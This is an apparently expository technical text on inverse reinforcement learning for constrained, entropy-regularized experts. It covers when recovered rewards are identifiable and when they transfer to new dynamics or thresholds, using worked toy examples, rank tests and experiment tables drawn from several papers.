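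When the constrained problem requires randomizing, the penalized problem must have ties, because a problem without constraints or entropy has a deterministic optimal policy. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If your opponent picks each move with equal probability, every strategy gives you the same expected winnings, so you cannot infer from your opponent's strategy that you should randomize too.

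Adding entropy with a small strength β to the single-state example breaks the ties and lowers the multiplier from 1 to 1 − β log 3. The better action then has a net advantage of β log 3, which makes choosing it with probability 3/4 the unique optimum. As β shrinks to zero, this advantage disappears and the ties return. Ying and colleagues prove a general version for problems where every policy visits every state for at least some minimum share of the time. For any fixed multiplier, a policy's value falls short of the best response's by at least a constant times β times its squared distance from that response. The optimum is therefore unique for every β > 0, but the guaranteed gap between it and other policies shrinks as β decreases.

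### Normal cones and the consistent rewards

Strong duality gives the optimal behaviour for a known reward. The learner instead needs the set of all rewards that make the observed behaviour optimal. Theorem 4.5 of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describes this set using the normal cone.

The normal cone of the feasible set at a point μ consists of all vectors h with h·(μ′ − μ) ≤ 0 for every feasible μ′, so no feasible move from μ makes progress in the direction h. A person in the middle of a room can make progress in any direction, so the cone there contains only the zero vector. Against a wall, the cone contains the arrows that point straight into the wall. In a corner, it contains the arrows that point straight into either wall and all the arrows between them. In our problem, h is a reward, and it belongs to the cone if an unregularized agent at μ could not gain by moving to another feasible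 occupancy measure.

The first part of the theorem is the usual first-order condition that μ is optimal for r exactly when r − ∇f(μ) lies in the normal cone at μ. If some feasible μ′ had (r − ∇f(μ))·(μ′ − μ) > 0, a small step towards it would improve the objective. If there is no such μ′, μ is optimal because the objective is concave. The paper also uses subgradients to prove this for regularizers without a gradient.

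By the second part, every h in the cone is the sum of a potential shaping term from U, a non-negative multiple of Ψ for each binding constraint, and an arbitrary reduction on each state-action pair that the expert never uses. All such sums belong to the cone because none of their terms contributes a positive amount to h·(μ′ − μ) for any feasible μ′. The shaping term contributes zero because μ and μ′ both satisfy the flow equations. A binding constraint with weight ξ contributes ξ(Ψ·μ′ − b), which cannot be positive because μ′ respects the limit. A reduction on an unused pair cannot contribute a positive amount because the pair's share can only go up from zero. The cone contains nothing else, by a standard result about sets defined by linear equations and inequalities.

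Slack constraints are absent from this list because they don't stop the agent from changing its behaviour when the reward changes. Suppose the learner increases the reward in proportion to a constraint's cost, which makes costly actions more attractive. If the constraint binds, the agent cannot take more of those actions, so its behaviour stays the same. If the constraint is slack, the agent can move towards the limit and generally would, and the learner would see the difference.

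Corollary 4.10 applies the theorem to steep regularizers such as entropy, which leave no pair unused. The rewards consistent with the expert are then

∇f(μᴱ) + U + cone of the binding constraint costs,

where the cone contains all sums of those costs with non-negative weights. For entropy, this extends the reward formula from the previous section:

r(s,a) = β log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)] + Σᵢ ξᵢ Ψᵢ(s,a).

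The learner can choose V freely, as before. It can also choose any ξᵢ ≥ 0 for each binding constraint, but ξᵢ must be zero for each slack one. The expert's actual multiplier is one of these choices, but the learner cannot determine which one from the expert's behaviour.

A binding constraint always enlarges the set of consistent rewards. The set would stay the same only if Ψ were itself a shaping term. Every policy would then have the same average cost, so a limit that binds for one policy would bind for all of them, which contradicts the assumption that some policy satisfies it strictly.

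A problem with 100 states and 4 actions has 400 reward values, and shaping already leaves 100 directions free. One binding constraint adds only one more, and the learner still has a lower bound in that direction. But that direction corresponds to how much the expert values what the constraint limits, which is often what the learner most wants to know.

In the toy machine, restricting the reward to depend only on the state is enough to identify it up to a constant from an unconstrained expert. With the constrained expert, this restriction does not rule out the extra direction, because the cost also depends only on the state. The learner can conclude that B's reward is at least 0.25 higher than A's, but cannot tell whether the difference is 1, the true value, or 100.

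### The capped two-action example

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour illustrate the theorem with a problem small enough to solve by hand (their Example 4.4). It is the single-state problem from the earlier sections, with rewards 0 and 2 and β = 1, plus a cap of 3/4 on the probability of the second action.

Without the cap, that probability would be e²/(1 + e²) ≈ 0.881, so the cap binds and the expert's policy is (1/4, 3/4). An unconstrained agent chooses these probabilities when the second action pays log 3 ≈ 1.10 more than the first, because the odds are three to one. The multiplier makes up the difference between this and the true gap:

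ξ = 2 − log 3 ≈ 0.90.

We can check strong duality directly. The constrained expert earns an average reward of 1.5 and an entropy bonus of 0.562, for a total of 2.062. With multiplier ξ, an unconstrained agent's best value is log(1 + e^(2−ξ)) + 0.75ξ, where the last term comes from the constraint threshold. At the optimal multiplier this equals log 4 + 0.676, which is also 2.062. The upper bound from Ying and colleagues holds too. Choosing both actions equally often has value 1.693 and leaves slack of 0.25, so the multiplier can be at most (2.062 − 1.693)/0.25 ≈ 1.48.

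The learner sees only the policy. The gradient of f at (1/4, 3/4) is about (−0.39, 0.71), and its entries differ by log 3. Shaping adds the same constant to both entries, while the cone adds any non-negative amount to the second. The consistent rewards are therefore all those that give the second action at least log 3 more than the first. Both the true gap of 2 and a gap of 50 satisfy this.

At a gap of exactly log 3, the expert would choose 3/4 even without the cap, so the constraint holds with equality but its multiplier is zero. The learner cannot distinguish this expert from one with a much larger gap, because both choose 3/4 under the cap.

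The lower bound is β log 3 for other values of β. It is only 0.11 when β = 0.1, so a capped expert that maximizes almost perfectly reveals little more than which action it prefers.

A learner who ignores the cap and applies the unconstrained theorem concludes that the gap is exactly log 3. If someone then removes the cap, an agent trained on this reward still takes the second action with probability 0.75, while the best policy for the true reward takes it with probability 0.881. Under the true reward, the agent's policy has value 2.062 and the best policy has value log(1 + e²) ≈ 2.127, so the agent loses about 0.065.

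Constrained inference avoids the false conclusion, but it doesn't determine which consistent reward the learner should use. Choosing the smallest gap leads to the same loss of 0.065. If the learner chooses a gap of 5, the agent takes the second action with probability 0.993 once the cap is gone and loses 0.100, which is worse than if the learner had ignored the cap.

The comparison changes if the true gap is larger. If the gap is 10, an agent that keeps taking the second action with probability 0.75 after the cap is lifted loses about 1.94, and this loss grows without limit as the gap grows. Overestimating the gap is much safer here. Even an agent that always takes the second action loses at most log(4/3) ≈ 0.29, for any true gap consistent with what the learner saw. This bound follows from the entropy formula for the best value and is specific to this example. The learner can only make the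 comparison if it knows that the true gap is at least log 3.

### Ignoring a known constraint

Proposition 3.4 is a reasonable argument for leaving constraints out of the inference if the goal is only to imitate the expert in the environment where the learner observed it. The expert is optimal for r − Ψξ in an ordinary unconstrained problem, so a learner can recover that reward with existing unconstrained methods, without knowing the costs or thresholds or solving a constrained problem. In the original environment, an agent trained on the recovered reward reproduces the expert's policy exactly and therefore satisfies the constraint.

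The first of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's two caveats is that the class of rewards the learner considers must be large enough to contain the penalty. Suppose the toy machine limits how often the agent presses "move", instead of how long it stays in B, and the learner considers only rewards that depend on the state. Any such reward makes an unconstrained agent head for B with the same probability from both states, because the two buttons lead to the same two places. A penalty on "move" lowers this probability in A, where the agent must press "move" to reach B, and raises it in B, where it can press "stay" instead. So if the limit binds and the learner ignores it, no reward in the learner's class explains the expert, even though the true reward is in the class.

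Second, the recovered reward may not transfer, because it includes a penalty calculated for the original limit. In the capped example, the recovered reward has a gap of log 3. The table compares the probability of the second action under different caps.

| New cap | True reward with the cap | Recovered reward, cap not enforced | Recovered reward, cap enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
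| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| None | 0.881 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If the cap becomes tighter, an agent that relies on the built-in penalty violates the new cap. Enforcing the new cap during training fixes this. But enforcement cannot help when the cap becomes looser, because the reward still includes the old penalty, which keeps the agent from using the extra freedom.

The built-in penalty can be wrong even if the limit stays the same, because the right penalty depends on the rest of the problem. Suppose the toy machine starts in B instead of A, with the same reward, dynamics and limit of 0.5. An agent with the recovered reward, which values B at 0.25, still moves to B with probability 0.556. It now spends 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.556 = 0.6 of its discounted time there, which exceeds the limit. Respecting the limit from this starting point requires a probability of 0.444, which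 corresponds to a multiplier of about 1.25 instead of 0.75 and makes B's net reward negative.

So a learner who knows the constraint has good reason to keep it separate from the reward and to enforce it again wherever the agent is deployed. The reward is still ambiguous in the direction of the cost. To resolve this ambiguity, the learner needs more information, such as a restriction on the reward that excludes this direction, or observations of the same expert under a limit that doesn't bind.

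## What must be recovered for a reward to work under all nearby dynamics

A learner who has observed one expert usually has to choose among many rewards that explain the expert's behaviour. The choice makes no difference in the original environment but can matter a great deal in a new one, as in the earlier examples with swapped buttons and lifted caps. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) prove exactly when the choice is harmless for all small changes to the dynamics and any change to the thresholds.

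### Exact generalization

Their Definition 4.11 takes the original dynamics P₀ and thresholds b₀, a set of new dynamics, and a set of new thresholds. Inference generalizes to the new sets if, for every combination of new dynamics and new thresholds, all the rewards that explain the expert under P₀ and b₀ lead to the same optimal behaviour. The true reward is one of them, so this behaviour is optimal for the true reward too. The costs Ψ stay the same.

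This is a property of the inference problem, not of any particular reward. A learner who picks the true reward will do well under any dynamics, but the definition requires that every reward the learner could have picked do well.

Theorem 4.12 assumes that the regularizer is strictly convex and steep, as entropy is, that some policy satisfies the original constraints strictly, and that the true reward belongs to the class the learner considers. A neighbourhood of P₀ is the set of all dynamics whose probabilities differ from those of P₀ by less than some margin. For any such neighbourhood, however small, inference generalizes to the neighbourhood and to all thresholds if and only if every reward in the class that explains the expert equals the true reward plus a constant.

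Adding a constant to the reward never changes the optimal behaviour, so a reward that is correct up to a constant works under all dynamics. The theorem therefore implies that a learner needs to know as much about the reward to guarantee exactly optimal behaviour under all slightly different dynamics as to guarantee it under all dynamics.

It follows that inference from one expert never generalizes in this sense if the learner considers every possible reward and there are at least two states (Corollary 4.13). The set of consistent rewards includes the true reward plus any shaping term, and with two or more states some shaping terms are not constant. More data cannot help, because the corollary already assumes that the learner knows the expert's policy exactly.

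### The stay/switch example with faulty buttons

The stay/switch example from the section on unconstrained experts has two states, a reward of 1 per step in state 1, γ = 0.5 and β = 1. From either state, the expert chooses the button that leads to state 1 with probability 0.622. Suppose that each button has the other button's effect with probability ε. Then ε = 0 gives the original machine, and ε = 1 swaps the two buttons' effects.

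The reward formula of Cao and colleagues lets the learner choose the values V(1) and V(2) freely. Let d = V(1) − V(2) be the difference the learner chose. Working through the soft Bellman equation for the faulty machine shows that an agent with the resulting reward presses the button that originally led to state 1 with log-odds of

0.5 − εd.

At ε = 0, d disappears from this expression, so the learner cannot infer d from the original expert. For any ε > 0, different choices of d give different policies. The table shows the probability of pressing the button that originally led to state 1, for the three rewards tabulated earlier.

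| Reward | Original (ε = 0) | 10% faulty (ε = 0.1) | Swapped (ε = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward (d = 1) | 0.622 | 0.599 | 0.378 |
| log π (d = 0) | 0.622 | 0.622 | 0.622 |
| Another solution (d = −2) | 0.622 | 0.668 | 0.924 |

Under the true reward, the agent adapts to the swap and still reaches state 1 with probability 0.622 at each step. Under the reward log π, the agent keeps its old policy, so it now moves to the unrewarded state with probability 0.622. This lowers its regularized return by about 0.12. The third reward lowers it by about 0.67.

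The reward log π fails in this way under any change of dynamics, not just a swap. Because the action probabilities add up to one, V = 0 solves the soft Bellman equation for this reward whatever the dynamics. The optimal policy for log π is therefore the expert's old policy under any dynamics, so a learner who settles on this reward gains nothing over copying the expert.

### Why small changes are enough

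One direction of the theorem is immediate, since adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the optimal policy. For the other direction, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour set the constraint thresholds so high that no constraint can bind. The unconstrained theory then applies, and a recovered reward gives the right behaviour under dynamics P only if its difference from the true reward is a shaping term for P. For the reward to work under all nearby dynamics, this difference must be a shaping term for all of them. So it is enough to find two nearby dynamics whose shaping subspaces share only the constants.

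They begin with two dynamics that need not be near P₀. Arrange the states in a line. Under the first dynamics, action 1 stays in place and action 2 moves to the next state along the line, or stays put at the end. Under the second dynamics, the two actions swap effects. Suppose that some reward change is a shaping term for both, with potential η under the first and ζ under the second. Write Dη for the potential of the next state along the line. The two actions then require

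η − γη = ζ − γDζ and η − γDη = ζ − γζ.

Adding the equations and writing δ = η − ζ gives (2−γ)δ = γDδ. Every entry of Dδ is an entry of δ, so none exceeds the largest entry of δ in absolute value. Since γ < 2−γ, the equation can hold only if δ = 0. The potentials are therefore equal, and either equation reduces to η = Dη. Each state has the same potential as the next one, so η is constant, and so is the reward change.

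The proof then brings this pair close to P₀ by mixing a small share τ of each of the two dynamics separately into P₀, which gives two new environments. Whether their shaping subspaces share more than the constants depends on the rank of a matrix. This rank reaches its maximum at τ = 1, so some square submatrix of that size has a non-zero determinant there. The determinant is a polynomial in τ, so it has only finitely many zeros and is non-zero at arbitrarily small values of τ. The proof also checks that some policy still satisfies the constraints strictly when the dynamics change slightly.

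In the stay/switch example, no mixing is necessary because the original machine and one whose buttons are faulty 1% of the time already share only the constants.

### How much the theorem asks for

The theorem requires exact agreement, so even a small loss counts as a failure. With buttons that are faulty 10% of the time, for example, the reward log π leads to the wrong policy, but the loss is only about 0.001. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) bound the loss instead of requiring it to be zero.

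The theorem also covers changes to the dynamics that may never happen. Consider a farmer who likes rain, in a model where the chance of rain tomorrow depends only on whether it rained today. Rolland and colleagues call a variable like this exogenous. Since no action affects the rain, a potential that depends only on rain has the same expected next value for every action. Any reward for rain alone is therefore a shaping term and cannot be inferred from the farmer's behaviour. Not knowing this reward is harmless in every environment where the farmer still cannot affect the rain. But every neighbourhood of the original dynamics contains some in which planting trees makes rain very slightly more likely, and there the farmer's liking for rain matters. A learner who can rule out such environments needs to recover less than the theorem requires.

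The theorem also allows the thresholds to take any value, and its proof relies on lifting the constraints completely. When the class of rewards is unrestricted, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect small changes in the thresholds to be enough, but they leave this unproven because a proof would need the optimal behaviour to vary continuously with the dynamics. Small changes are enough in the capped two-action example. If the cap rises from 0.75 to 0.76, an agent with the true gap of 2 moves to 0.76, while an agent with the smallest consistent gap, log 3, stays at 0.75.

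Finally, "up to a constant" is the right standard only for rewards of the form r(s,a). If rewards may also depend on the next state, shaping terms cancel under any dynamics, as noted earlier, so the learner can leave them undetermined. The learner must instead determine how the reward is spread over possible next states. With n states and k actions, averaging over next states reduces n²k numbers to nk, which adds nk(n−1) free directions. (The count printed in the paper works out to n(nk−1), which is too high.) In the stay/switch example, the four added directions are the rewards for the four transitions that never happen, and swapping the buttons makes exactly these four happen. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that their proof would need changes to cover this case.

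### Restricting the rewards in advance

Since an unrestricted class always fails, a learner with only one expert has to rule out some rewards in advance. The usual way is to assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, r = Φw. The matrix Φ has one row per state-action pair and one column per feature, and the learner finds the weights w. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes the same assumption but lets the learner observe the expert in further environments.

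Suppose two rewards in this class both explain the expert. Their difference is a combination of features. It is also a shaping term plus a combination of constraint costs, by the theorem on binding constraints. If zero is the only vector that has both forms, the two rewards are equal and the learner has found the true one.

Proposition 4.14 turns this into a test. Let Ξ be the matrix that contains one shaping vector for each state, with a potential of 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, followed by the constraint costs. If

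rank [Φ, Ξ] = rank Φ + rank Ξ,

then the true reward is the only one in the class that explains the expert.

The learner can run this test before seeing any demonstrations, because it depends only on the features, the dynamics, the discount factor and the costs. The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. For example, it includes the costs of slack constraints, which do not add to the ambiguity. The same proof works if Ξ contains only the costs of the binding constraints, which the learner can identify once it has seen the expert.

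A class that contains the constant rewards always fails the test, because constants are shaping terms. This failure by itself doesn't matter for generalization, because Theorem 4.12 only requires identifying the reward up to a constant. The same argument shows that, for such a class, a rank exactly one below the sum is enough to do so. Rolland and colleagues distinguish the same two cases in their version for two unconstrained experts.

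### When state-only rewards help

The most common restriction is that the reward depends only on the state. In the stay/switch example, suppose the learner also knows that the reward in state 2 is zero. With the state-action pairs in the order (1, stay), (1, switch), (2, stay), (2, switch), the only feature is the column (1, 1, 0, 0). The shaping vectors are (0.5, 1, 0, −0.5) and (0, −0.5, 0.5, 1). No combination of them gives the feature, so the rank is 3, which equals the number of features (1) plus the number of shaping vectors (2). The test therefore passes, and the learner recovers the reward of 1 exactly.

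A limit on the time spent in state 1 also has the cost (1, 1, 0, 0). Adding this limit raises the sum of the ranks to 4 but leaves the joint rank at 3, so the test fails. The toy machine with a limit on time in B fails the test for the same reason.

A limit on pressing "switch" does pass the test, because its cost, (0, 1, 0, 1), is independent of the other three columns. Suppose the agent is equally likely to start in each state and may press "switch" at most 36.7% of the time, compared with 48.5% for the unconstrained expert. The constrained expert stays with probability 0.744 in state 1 and 0.483 in state 2, or log-odds of 1.07 and −0.07. The constraint's multiplier acts as a penalty on switching, which raises the log-odds of staying equally in both states. A preference for state 1 raises them in state 1 and lowers them by the same amount in state 2, so averaging the two log-odds cancels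 the preference and leaves the multiplier, 0.5. The reward formula then gives a reward of 1 in state 1. The learner can therefore recover both the reward and the multiplier, even though the constraint binds.

This all assumes that the true reward is in the class, which the rank test cannot check. Suppose the expert's reward also includes a penalty of 0.2 per switch. Under the same limit, the expert behaves exactly as before, because the multiplier falls from 0.5 to 0.3 and keeps the total penalty per switch at 0.5, the value at which the limit holds with equality. The learner still finds a reward in its class that fits perfectly, and wrongly infers that the expert's reward has no switching penalty. No amount of data from the constrained expert would expose this error. Once the limit is lifted, the learner predicts that the expert will stay in state 1 with probability 0.622 instead of the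 correct 0.674.

Even when the state-only assumption is true, it helps only if actions have different effects. The farmer's liking for rain depends only on the state, but it remains undetectable. Estimates are also unreliable when actions have almost the same effects. If each button in the stay/switch machine worked as labelled only 51% of the time, the machine would still pass the test, but the reward of 1 would shift the expert's log-odds by only 0.01. A measurement error of that size could double the estimated reward or reduce it to zero.

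Cao and colleagues make the same point about their uniqueness results, whose stability depends on how well conditioned the linear equations are. Rolland and colleagues add that a rank test can mislead a learner who has only estimated the dynamics, because small errors easily change the rank. Noise tends to raise it, so a problem that should fail the test may appear to pass. Checking how close the matrix is to losing rank is safer than checking the rank alone.

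### The gridworld test

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested these predictions in a grid of 36 cells, where an agent can move up, down, left or right. Each move succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise takes the agent to a random neighbouring cell. Two cells give a reward of 0.5 and the rest give none. The agent may spend at most 2% of its discounted time in each of two restricted rectangular regions. The regularizer is entropy with β = 1.

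They compared two classes of state-only rewards. The smaller class has 20 features, one for each cell on the edge of the grid, so the reward is zero in the 16 interior cells. The larger class has 36 features, one for every cell. The smaller class passes the rank test, but the larger one fails because it contains the constants and, more importantly, the costs of both restricted regions.

For each class, they inferred a reward twice, once accounting for the constraints and once ignoring them. They then computed the optimal policy for each recovered reward, both with the original constraints enforced and with them lifted, and measured how much regularized return each policy lost under the true reward.

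| Inference and reward class | Loss with original constraints | Loss with constraints lifted |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained, 20 features | 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Constrained, 36 features | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0017 |
| Unconstrained, 20 features | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Unconstrained, 36 features | 0.010 | 0.59 |

Only constrained inference with 20 features, the combination the proposition covers, has essentially no loss in either column. With 36 features, constrained inference reproduces the expert under the original constraints but loses a little once they are lifted. The theory does not guarantee that this loss is small. A reward with a huge bonus for the restricted cells would explain the expert equally well and could do far worse without the constraints, so the loss of 0.0017 depends on which of the consistent rewards the algorithm found.

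Ignoring the constraints does much more damage, because the recovered reward then has to include penalties for the restricted regions. The 20-feature class fits badly because it cannot penalize interior cells. The 36-feature class can, and its loss under the original constraints is ten times smaller. But the penalties remain in the reward after the constraints are removed, which produces the largest loss of all, so a good fit in the original environment was a poor guide to transfer. In theory, the 36-feature class should fit perfectly under the original constraints, because it contains the true reward minus the exact penalties. The remaining loss of 0.010 is probably due to the optimization not fully converging.

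The algorithm received the expert's true occupancy measure instead of recorded trajectories, so the experiment tests the algebra but not how well the method works with limited data. It also changed only the thresholds and kept the dynamics fixed, which leaves half of Theorem 4.12 untested. The best result relied on knowing in advance that the interior cells have zero reward. The rank test also requires the learner to know the dynamics and the constraints. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour suggest that learning from several experts with different dynamics and constraints may reduce this problem.

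## Several experts whose policies are known exactly

With only one expert, a shaping subspace of rewards remains possible, however rich the data. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits this result to Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and to Cao and colleagues. To rule out more rewards without restricting them in advance, the learner needs to see behaviour for the same reward under other dynamics or another discount factor. In this section, several experts share a reward and a regularization strength β, and the learner knows each expert's policy exactly. We start with the case where no constraint binds.

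### What two experts leave undetermined

Call the two experts' dynamics P₀ and P₁, and their shaping subspaces U₀ and U₁. The rewards that explain one expert are r + U₀, and those that explain the other are r + U₁. A reward that explains both has to be in both sets, so the learner is left with

r + (U₀ ∩ U₁).

More experts add more subspaces to the intersection. Every shaping subspace contains the constants, so at best the intersection contains only the constants.

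Cao and colleagues proved the first version of this result for entropy-regularized experts. Their condition concerns pairs of functions v₀ and v₁ that satisfy

v₀(s) − γ₀E₀[v₀(s′)] = v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] for every state and action,

where the subscripts on E refer to the two environments. If at least one function in every such pair is constant, the two experts determine the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reads the condition in terms of potentials: identification fails if a potential in one environment and a different potential in the other can change the reward in the same non-trivial way.

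This condition covers all possible functions, which makes it awkward to check, and Cao and colleagues did not check it in their own experiments. Rolland and colleagues turned it into an equivalent rank test. Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities, with one row per state-action pair and one column per next state. Let E be the matrix of the same shape with a 1 where the row's pair belongs to the column's state, and 0 elsewhere. The columns of E − γP span the shaping subspace. They are also linearly independent, because the rows for any single action form the matrix I − γPₐ, which is invertible. So with n states each subspace has dimension n, and the usual formula for the dimension of an intersection gives

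dim(U₀ ∩ U₁) = 2n − rank [E − γP₀, E − γP₁].

The intersection contains only the constants exactly when its dimension is 1. Two experts therefore identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix has rank 2n − 1. If the experts' discount factors differ, each block of the matrix uses the discount factor of its own expert. For k experts, the corresponding matrix needs rank kn − 1.

Most pairs of dynamics pass. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's mixing argument from the previous section shows that every pair has passing pairs arbitrarily close to it. It also implies that a pair drawn at random from a continuous distribution passes with probability one, because the failing pairs are the zeros of a set of polynomials in the transition probabilities. But real environments are not drawn at random, and their structure can make every available pair fail.

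### Swapping the buttons

In the stay/switch machine, with γ = 0.5 and β = 1, let one expert use the original machine and the other use the version whose buttons have swapped effects. With the pairs in the order (1, stay), (1, switch), (2, stay), (2, switch), the matrix is

| | Original, state 1 | Original, state 2 | Swapped, state 1 | Swapped, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, stay | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
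| 1, switch | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2, stay | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 2, switch | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

In every row, the two "original" columns add up to 0.5, and so do the two "swapped" columns, so the rank is at most 3. The first three columns are linearly independent, so the rank is exactly 3, which is the rank needed to pass the test (2 × 2 − 1).

We can now solve for the reward. Both experts head for state 1 with probability 0.622, which means that they press opposite buttons. Let d be the unknown difference V(1) − V(2) in the original machine, and e the same difference in the swapped machine. The reward formula gives two expressions for each difference in reward, one from each expert:

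- "stay" minus "switch" in state 1: 0.5 − 0.5d = −0.5 + 0.5e
- "stay" in state 1 minus "stay" in state 2: 0.5 + 0.5d = −0.5 + 1.5e

The only solution is d = e = 1, so both buttons earn the same in state 1. The same calculation shows that this is also true in state 2. Each step in state 1 earns 1 more than a step in state 2. The learner can conclude this from the two policies, whereas in the section on unconstrained experts it had to assume that the reward depended only on the state.

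In larger problems, the learner solves the same linear equations by least squares. The algorithm that Rolland and colleagues printed for this needs two corrections. It inverts a matrix that is singular whenever the test for identification up to a constant passes, so the learner has to fix one of the values first or use a pseudoinverse. The value terms in the algorithm's last step also have the wrong sign.

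The policies of two experts can also contradict the model, which a single expert's policy never can. The example has four equations but only three unknowns (d, e and the offset between the two sets of values), so one equation is left to check the model. It requires the log-odds of pressing "stay", summed over the two states, to be the same for both experts, and here both sums are zero. If the expert in the swapped machine, but not the other, had a penalty of 0.2 for pressing "switch", its sum would be 0.4 and the learner would detect that the two rewards differ.

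The check does not catch every difference between the experts' rewards. Suppose the expert in the swapped machine values state 1 at 2 instead of 1. Both sums are still zero, and the learner finds a reward that fits both experts perfectly. In this reward, state 1 is worth 1.25 more than state 2 when the agent presses "stay" and 1.75 more when it presses "switch", which is true of neither expert. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one expert in an environment that changes over time, as financial markets do, because a shared reward is then more plausible, provided the expert has time to adapt to each change.

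Rolland and colleagues extend the result to any strongly convex, differentiable regularizer. As in the single-expert case, this extension is too broad unless the regularizer is steep or every expert gives every action positive probability.

### Two discount factors

The experts can also share the same dynamics and differ only in their discount factors. Cao and colleagues showed that two discount factors can be enough to identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues found that they are enough exactly when the stacked differences between the actions' transition matrices have rank n − 1, which is the same test as for one expert with a state-only reward. Observing a second discount factor therefore replaces the assumption that the reward is state-only.

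To see why, suppose potentials v₀ and v₁ produce the same reward change under discount factors γ₀ and γ₁. Rearranging gives

v₀(s) − v₁(s) = E[γ₀v₀(s′) − γ₁v₁(s′)].

The left side does not depend on the action, so the expected next value of u = γ₀v₀ − γ₁v₁ is the same for every action. If the stacked differences have rank n − 1, only constant functions have this property, so u is a constant c. Then v₀ − v₁ also equals c, and since γ₀ ≠ γ₁, both potentials are constant. Conversely, any non-constant u with this property gives a pair of non-constant potentials, so identification fails.

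The original stay/switch machine passes the test. An expert with γ = 0.9 heads for state 1 with probability 0.711, compared with 0.622 for γ = 0.5. Solving the equations gives a value difference of 1 for both experts and the same reward as before.

### Pairs that fail

Very different environments can still fail the test. Suppose the learner watches two farmers like the one in the previous section, with two states (rain and dry) and two actions that do not affect the weather. Rain follows rain 90% of the time for one farmer and 50% for the other. For both, the shaping subspace consists of all rewards that depend only on the weather, so U₀ = U₁ and the rank is 2 instead of 3.

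A third climate would not help, because Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts identifies the reward up to a constant if the state includes an exogenous variable such as the rain. The same rain-dependent change to the reward can come from a different potential in each climate.

Another failing example from the same paper has three states, two actions, and the same dynamics under two discount factors. The entries are the probabilities of moving to states 1, 2 and 3.

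| From | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 |
| State 2 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 |
| State 3 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 |

From any state, both actions have the same probability of leading to state 3. They differ only in how they split the rest between states 1 and 2. The stacked difference therefore has rank 1 instead of 2, so two discount factors give rank 4 instead of 5 and leave one direction free besides the constants. But the agent can influence state 3, unlike the weather. It is more likely to reach state 3 from state 1 than from state 2, so its choice now affects the chance of being there two steps later. An expert with a third discount factor removes the extra direction, since the matrix for all three has rank 8 = 3 × 3 − 1.

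### Known features and estimated dynamics

Restricting the rewards helps here as it did with one expert. If the reward is a weighted sum of d linearly independent features, the remaining ambiguity is the part of U₀ ∩ U₁ that the features can express. Rolland and colleagues test for this ambiguity using the rank of a larger matrix that includes the features. If the rank is 2n + d, the learner recovers the reward exactly. If the features can express a constant reward, the rank is at most 2n + d − 1, and at that rank the learner recovers the reward up to a constant. Recovery can be possible even with an exogenous variable, provided that no combination of features rewards that variable alone.

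For a learner who has only estimated the dynamics, Rolland and colleagues use singular values to measure how close the matrix is to losing rank. The smallest singular value of [E − γP₀, E − γP₁] is zero when the discount factors are equal or different, because of the constants, and the second smallest is positive exactly when the test passes. Suppose the estimate of each action's transition matrix is within ε of the truth in spectral norm (the most that the error can stretch a vector of length 1). With m actions, the true pair passes if the second smallest singular value of the estimated matrix is greater than

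ε √(2m) max(γ₀, γ₁).

The theorem as printed refers to eigenvalues, but its proof uses singular values, which a rectangular matrix requires.

For the original and swapped machines, the second smallest singular value is 1 and the bound is ε. If every button in both machines actually has the wrong effect with probability p, the error is 2p, so the theorem guarantees identification for every p below 0.5. At p = 0.5 the buttons have random effects in both machines, and the test fails. The margin is much smaller if the second machine is a copy of the original whose buttons are faulty 1% of the time. The singular value is then about 0.009, and an error of half a percentage point in the fault probabilities is enough to lose the guarantee.

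### Transfer without full identification

A learner who has a particular new environment in mind may not need to identify the reward up to a constant. Let U₂ be the shaping subspace of that environment. Every reward that explains the two experts leads to the optimal policy there if and only if

U₀ ∩ U₁ is contained in U₂.

Any remaining ambiguity is then shaping in the new environment too, so it doesn't affect behaviour. Equivalently, the learner would learn nothing more about the reward from watching a third expert in the new environment. Rolland and colleagues express this as another rank condition, which requires that adding the new environment to the matrix raise its rank by exactly n.

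This requirement is weaker than the one in the previous section, which covered all small changes to the dynamics. For example, a reward inferred from the two farmers generalizes to any third climate in which actions still do not affect the weather.

For experts who differ only in their discount factors, the paper gives a simple sufficient condition for transfer to any third discount factor: some action's transition matrix commutes with those of all the other actions. This means that taking that action just before or just after any other gives the same probabilities for the resulting state. An action that never changes the state meets the condition because its matrix is the identity. The three-state example has no such action, and transfer from two discount factors to a third fails there.

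### The experiments

Rolland and colleagues tested the rank conditions on random problems, a grid, and a model of business investment. As in the previous section's gridworld test, the learner had the experts' exact policies instead of recorded demonstrations.

| Problem | States | Difference between the experts' environments | Rank | Rank needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random transitions | 18 | All transition probabilities | 35 | 35 |
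| Grid | 100 | Chance of a random move, 0.2 or 0.4 | 199 | 199 |
| Investment | 400 | Size of productivity shocks, 0.02 or 0.04 | 552 | 799 |
| Investment, 3 features | 400 | Same | 803 | 803 |

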